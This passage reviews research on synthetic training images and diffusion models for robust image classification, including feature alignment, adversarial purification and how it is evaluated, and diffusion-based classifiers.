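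Sometimes a group is rare only because two common features seldom occur together. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. A generator can learn about waterbirds and land from the common cases, then combine them. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) pretrains a classifier on generated images with equal numbers from each group. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group was about 88% to 89%, close to its average of 90%, with either 5,000 or 20,000 generated images. This is an easier case than a rare disease because the generator can learn everything it needs from the common groups.

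### Generated text

The best-known use of generated training data outside images is in language models. Odunlami and colleagues cite Gunasekar and colleagues (2024), who found that small language models trained on synthetic text matched larger ones on coding tests. Geng and colleagues note that researchers also prompt powerful commercial models to write examples of following instructions, then train smaller models on them.

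In such cases, the generator has usually learned much more than the model trained on its output. The benefit resembles that of Imagen, which passed on what it had learned from other images. We can therefore infer little from it about whether fitting a model to a training set and sampling from it helps.

Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models is closer to that situation. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), whom Odunlami and colleagues cite, found that this erases the rarest cases in the original distribution. The effect should be much weaker when a classifier trains once on generated data and keeps the real data as well. But it suggests the same weakness as the medical results, because a generator loses rare cases first.

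### Why an attacker makes generated images more useful

On CIFAR-10, generated images removed about the same share of errors in ordinary training as in adversarial training, so the main difference between the two settings is how well the alternatives work. In ordinary training, Siedel and colleagues reached 96.83% clean accuracy with TrivialAugment alone, a full percentage point more than with generated images alone. Combining generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment gave 96.66%, no better than TrivialAugment alone. In adversarial training, Carmon and colleagues had found that comparable methods gave almost no improvement, which leaves new photographs as the main alternative to generated images.

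Ordinary training also seems to make better use of real images than adversarial training does. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a million diffusion images worked better than the 50,000 real images the generator had learned from. Without an attacker, real images worked better than generated ones in the ImageNet, cell and skin-lesion experiments, even where the generator had also learned from outside data. If a classifier already extracts most of the information in its training set, samples from a model of that set add little.

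The generator's faults may also matter more without an attacker. Current generators get shapes mostly right and textures wrong, and an ordinary classifier relies on both. An attacker allowed to change every colour value by 8/255 can overwrite faint textures, so a robust classifier has to do without them and loses less when they are unrealistic. This explanation is untested, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues' comparison of shapes and textures could be repeated using adversarially trained classifiers to check it. If it is right, the gap between training on real images and training on generated ones should shrink as the perturbation budget grows.

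## Can a generative model contribute more than samples?

Most training recipes use a diffusion model only to generate images. But its network also computes features of any image it denoises, and its denoising errors give an estimate of how likely the image is. Huang and colleagues use the features to guide a classifier during training. Other researchers use the diffusion model after training, either to clean each input before classification or to classify the input directly.

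If the diffusion model was trained only on the classifier's training set, its features have the same information limit as its samples, so they can help only by letting the classifier use that set better.

### Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model

Huang and colleagues found that, among the robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, robustness correlated weakly with how similar a network's features were to those of EDM, the diffusion model used to make most recent generated training sets. More robust networks also tend to be more accurate on clean images, which could explain the correlation. To test whether the similarity itself improves robustness, Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to imitate EDM's features.

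To extract the features of a CIFAR-10 image, they add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. EDM's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this is about 13 of the 256 colour levels. They feed the noisy image and its class label to EDM, stop at the narrowest part of the network, and average the values there over all positions in the image. A small amount of noise works best because it hides details irrelevant to the class but leaves the object recognisable.

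The classifier sees the attacked version of the same image. Write $u(x+\delta)$ for its features and $v(x+n,y)$ for EDM's, where $n$ is the noise. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(P(u(x+\delta)),\, v(x+n,y)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of features point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. $P$ is a small three-layer network that converts the classifier's features into EDM's format. Training adjusts the classifier and $P$ but leaves EDM unchanged. EDM's features come from the original image, so the extra term rewards the classifier for extracting the same content from the attacked version.

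The weight $\lambda$ is 1.2 in all the main experiments. Huang and colleagues chose it by trying several values with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy stopped improving once $\lambda$ became too large. They later tried 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. All three values did better than training without alignment, and 1.2 gave the highest robust accuracy.

Alignment makes CIFAR training only about 4% longer, because extracting the features takes one partial pass through EDM, while adversarial training already needs ten attack steps per image. On ImageNet, with a larger diffusion model and three attack steps, training takes 13% longer. The classifier doesn't need $P$ or the diffusion model after training, so it runs as fast as one trained without alignment.

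### Gains on top of generated images

Both networks in each comparison below trained on generated images, so the difference measures what the features add.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean, without → with | Robust, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
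| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% → 69.85% | 35.72% → 36.27% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

Most of the gains in robust accuracy are below one point, but they are consistent and larger than the variation between repeated runs (standard deviation at most 0.23 points). With a million generated images, 400 epochs with alignment gave slightly higher robust accuracy than 800 epochs without it. Clean accuracy also rose.

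Alignment helps more when the classifier has less to learn from. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, alignment raised a WRN-34-10's robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. On ImageNet, alignment raised robust accuracy by 2.18 points for a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch, compared with 0.65 points for the DINOv3-initialized ViT-B/16 in the table.

For ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet, the gains from generated images and feature alignment are almost additive. Compared with adversarial training on real images alone, generated images added 4.94 points of robust accuracy, alignment added 2.37, and the two together added 7.02. The gains overlapped more for ViT-B/16, at 3.26, 1.33 and 3.91 points respectively.

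Aligning features also helped more against ℓ2 attacks, which training did not include, than against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a million generated images, alignment raised the WRN-28-10's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 2.49 points, over three times its ℓ∞ gain. On ImageNet, it raised the ViT-B/16's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 50.75% to 55.81%, which more than made up for the accuracy that network had lost by training on generated images.

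### How features and samples change the classifier

Generated images slightly reduced the number of principal components a classifier needs to retain nearly all its clean accuracy, whereas alignment increased that number. Huang and colleagues also projected the features of attacked images onto the leading components to find how many gave the highest robust accuracy.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Components for clean accuracy | Components for best robust accuracy |
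| --- | --- | --- |
| Real images only | 14 | 9 |
| Real images, with alignment | 42 | 22 |
| Real and generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Real and generated images, with alignment | 15 | 23 |

In the network they plotted, robust accuracy rose and then fell as they included more components, which suggests that attacks mainly exploit the less important components. With alignment, roughly twice as many components were useful under attack. This fits their separate finding that adversarial training makes features more stable but less varied, while diffusion features are more varied and still fairly stable.

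A second analysis used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's features from a small number of simpler ones. Both generated images and alignment made the features easier to rebuild, but only alignment spread the simpler features that each image activated across more distinct directions. Generated images and alignment therefore seem to change a classifier in different ways. However, these measurements describe individual trained networks and don't show that more distinct directions cause greater robustness.

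### Is it the denoising that matters?

Training on noisy images is not enough to make a network as good a target as EDM. Huang and colleagues took the part of EDM's network that computes the features and trained it from scratch to classify images with the same amount of noise. The resulting network was about as accurate as a linear classifier on EDM's features. But using it as the target instead of EDM lowered robust accuracy from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% the classifier reached without alignment. The change also made the classifier more sensitive to fine detail, which attacks tend to exploit.

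This is fairly strong evidence that the architecture, the noise and the accuracy of the target are not enough to explain the gain. It is weaker evidence that the generative objective is the reason, because the two targets differ in other ways. EDM was trained on many noise levels, while the control was trained on only one. EDM also receives the correct label when it computes its features. The weight $\lambda=1.2$ came from experiments with diffusion features, so another value might have suited the control better.

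Huang and colleagues also tried features from DINOv3, CLIP and MAE on ImageNet. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even with $\lambda$ as low as 0.1. They suggest this happened because these networks never learned to deal with noise. MAE learns by filling in missing parts of images, so if they are right, learning to reconstruct images isn't enough and the network must learn to denoise them. But the collapse could also have a technical cause. The ImageNet diffusion model's own features had two channels with abnormally large values, which made the features a poor target until the researchers corrected those values.

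Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5 helped on CIFAR-10, even though the model learned to denoise other images. They raised robust accuracy by only 0.25 points, compared with 0.74 for EDM's features, but raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 2.03 points. The amount of noise mattered little, with accuracy staying between 63.91% and 64.30% for standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.5.

A cleaner test would train one network to denoise and another to classify, over the same range of noise levels and with neither given the label as an input. It would then tune $\lambda$ separately for each. Learning to denoise probably produces unusually good targets, but we don't yet know which property of the features is responsible.

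### Using the features directly

If diffusion features are already robust, a classifier could use them without adversarial training. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) tried this in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, using diffusion models trained without labels. They added noise to each input, extracted features from the unchanged diffusion model, and trained only a linear layer or a single attention layer to classify them. On CIFAR-10, they trained this layer for 20 epochs without adversarial examples.

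Yagoda and colleagues reported 81% clean accuracy and 46% accuracy under AutoAttack when they used an attention layer and a moderate amount of noise. With more noise, clean accuracy fell to 73% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 56%. They present the method as a low-compute alternative and acknowledge that it is less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks, both with and without an attack.

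Their own results suggest that AutoAttack was not working properly. A 20-step PGD attack lowered the accuracy of these two classifiers to 34% and 39%, well below the AutoAttack figures, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. This is probably because the classifier draws new noise every time it runs, so a gradient computed for one draw may be a poor guide for the attack's next step.

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise before each step. Huang and colleagues applied a simple version to the classifier with 46.0% reported accuracy, and its accuracy fell to 17.3%. They also tested a linear classifier on EDM's features, holding the noise fixed so that randomness could not interfere with the attack. This classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but fell far short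 of adversarial training.

Training the diffusion model's encoder adversarially, with a classification layer on top, works better than leaving the encoder unchanged. It reached 55.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without generated images. This is about two percentage points below the WRN-34-10 that used the diffusion features only as a target, and each epoch took 35% longer than for an ordinary WRN-34-10. The features are evidently more useful as a target for training a separate robust classifier than as part of the classifier itself.

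### Cleaning the input

Adversarial purification uses a generative model to remove adversarial perturbations from an image before an ordinary classifier processes it. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds noise to the input, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. In principle, the noise masks the perturbation and the denoising restores a natural image. The classifier needs no adversarial training, and the method isn't specific to one threat model.

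The amount of noise is hard to choose. Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, an ℓ2 change of 1.74. If we add noise with standard deviation 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, someone who knew both the original and the altered image could still tell which one we had added noise to with probability $\Phi(1.74/0.5)$, or about 99.97%. Enough noise to hide the change would also hide much of the picture, and the diffusion model might then restore an image of a different class.

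So the noise alone does not erase the perturbation, and the denoising may not either. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers they will use. It concluded that the purifiers mostly rely on randomness to hide the best direction of attack and have little ability to remove the perturbation.

This makes purifiers hard to evaluate, and many early results were too optimistic. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) warned that randomness and repeated passes through the network obscure the gradients that standard attacks need. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, compare AutoAttack with PGD that averages over the noise. These are their figures for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

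| Defence | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 63.06% | 46.84% |
| NADD | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| Adversarial training with generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.38% | 66.01% |

Both figures in each row are upper bounds, so the lower one is the better basis for comparison. By that figure, NADD is almost four points worse than adversarial training, although it looks much better under AutoAttack alone.

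*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that an attack using a single gradient averaged over the noise can still be ineffective, and that testing each attacked image only once understates the risk. If a random defence fails on an image 20% of the time, an attacker who submits that image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffBreak* reports that purification's robustness collapses when the evaluation accounts for both randomness and repeated submission.

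Purification is also slow. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image for DiffPure on one H100 processor, and 47 seconds for a later version that repeats the process eight times. The later version would take 27 days to purify the 50,000 validation images once. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per image; it adds more noise than DiffPure but keeps pulling the image back towards the neighbourhood of the original. An attack with 20 steps and 20 noise draws per step needs 400 purifications of each image, so researchers usually test only a few hundred images.

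NADD reached 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The ConvNeXt-B trained with generated images and alignment reached 56.42% at the same budget, though it is a stronger network to begin with. Nguyen and colleagues claim an overall record for NADD, but they compare it only with older adversarially trained networks.

The newest purifiers optimise the image directly. At each step, *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) denoises the image at two or three noise levels and moves it towards a combination of the results. Higher noise removes more of the attack but also more of the image's detail. With two noise levels, the method scored 88.27% on CIFAR-10 under an attack that approximated the gradient, and 71.09% under a version of AutoAttack that followed the whole optimisation and averaged over the noise.

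A variant that also uses a learned model of typical adversarial perturbations scored 87.50% under the fuller attack, more than ten points above the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, but on only 128 images. In the same paper, a version of DiffPure that uses EDM scored 0% under *DiffBreak*'s attack, which makes smooth changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place. The new variant scored 90.10% under that attack, on 64 images. Other groups have not yet attacked the variant, and given how earlier purifiers have fared, we need larger tests from them before relying on such results.

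In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead use networks that reconstruct missing patches of an image from the visible ones. They found that an attack changes which patches the network treats as related, so they adjust the input to undo those changes. They report the best results so far on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Classifying by denoising

A class-conditional diffusion model can also work as a classifier. We add noise to the image, ask the model to denoise it as a cat, as a dog and so on, and choose the class that gives the most accurate reconstruction. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) turns the errors into probabilities:

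$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{-E_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{-E_k(x)}}$$

Here $E_y(x)$ is the weighted squared error when the model denoises $x$ as class $y$, averaged over noise levels and random draws. If there are two classes, with errors of 2 and 3, the first class gets a probability of 73%.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule when the classes are equally common. Apart from a constant, $-E_y(x)$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x\mid y)$, the log-probability of the image given the class. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) derives the formula by assuming that the gap between the bound and the true value is close to zero for every class. An equal gap for every class would be enough, since it would cancel out of the fraction. If the gaps differ, the classifier favours classes with smaller gaps.

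To fool this classifier, an attacker has to make the image easier to denoise as the wrong class than as the right one, on average over many noise levels. The 2024 paper reports state-of-the-art robustness under several threat models without training on any attacks. Randomised smoothing can also certify the classifier's robustness. Huang and colleagues add that such classifiers make errors similar to people's and depend less on misleading cues such as the background.

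The computation grows with the number of classes. If each class needs 100 noisy copies, a CIFAR-10 image takes 1,000 passes through the diffusion model and an ImageNet image takes 100,000, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one pass per image. This makes a full test on ImageNet impractical, so there is little evidence from tasks with many classes. According to Dou and colleagues, Mei and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by redesigning the diffusion model to turn a photograph into one of a set of easily distinguished label images, so it doesn't have to produce a realistic picture.
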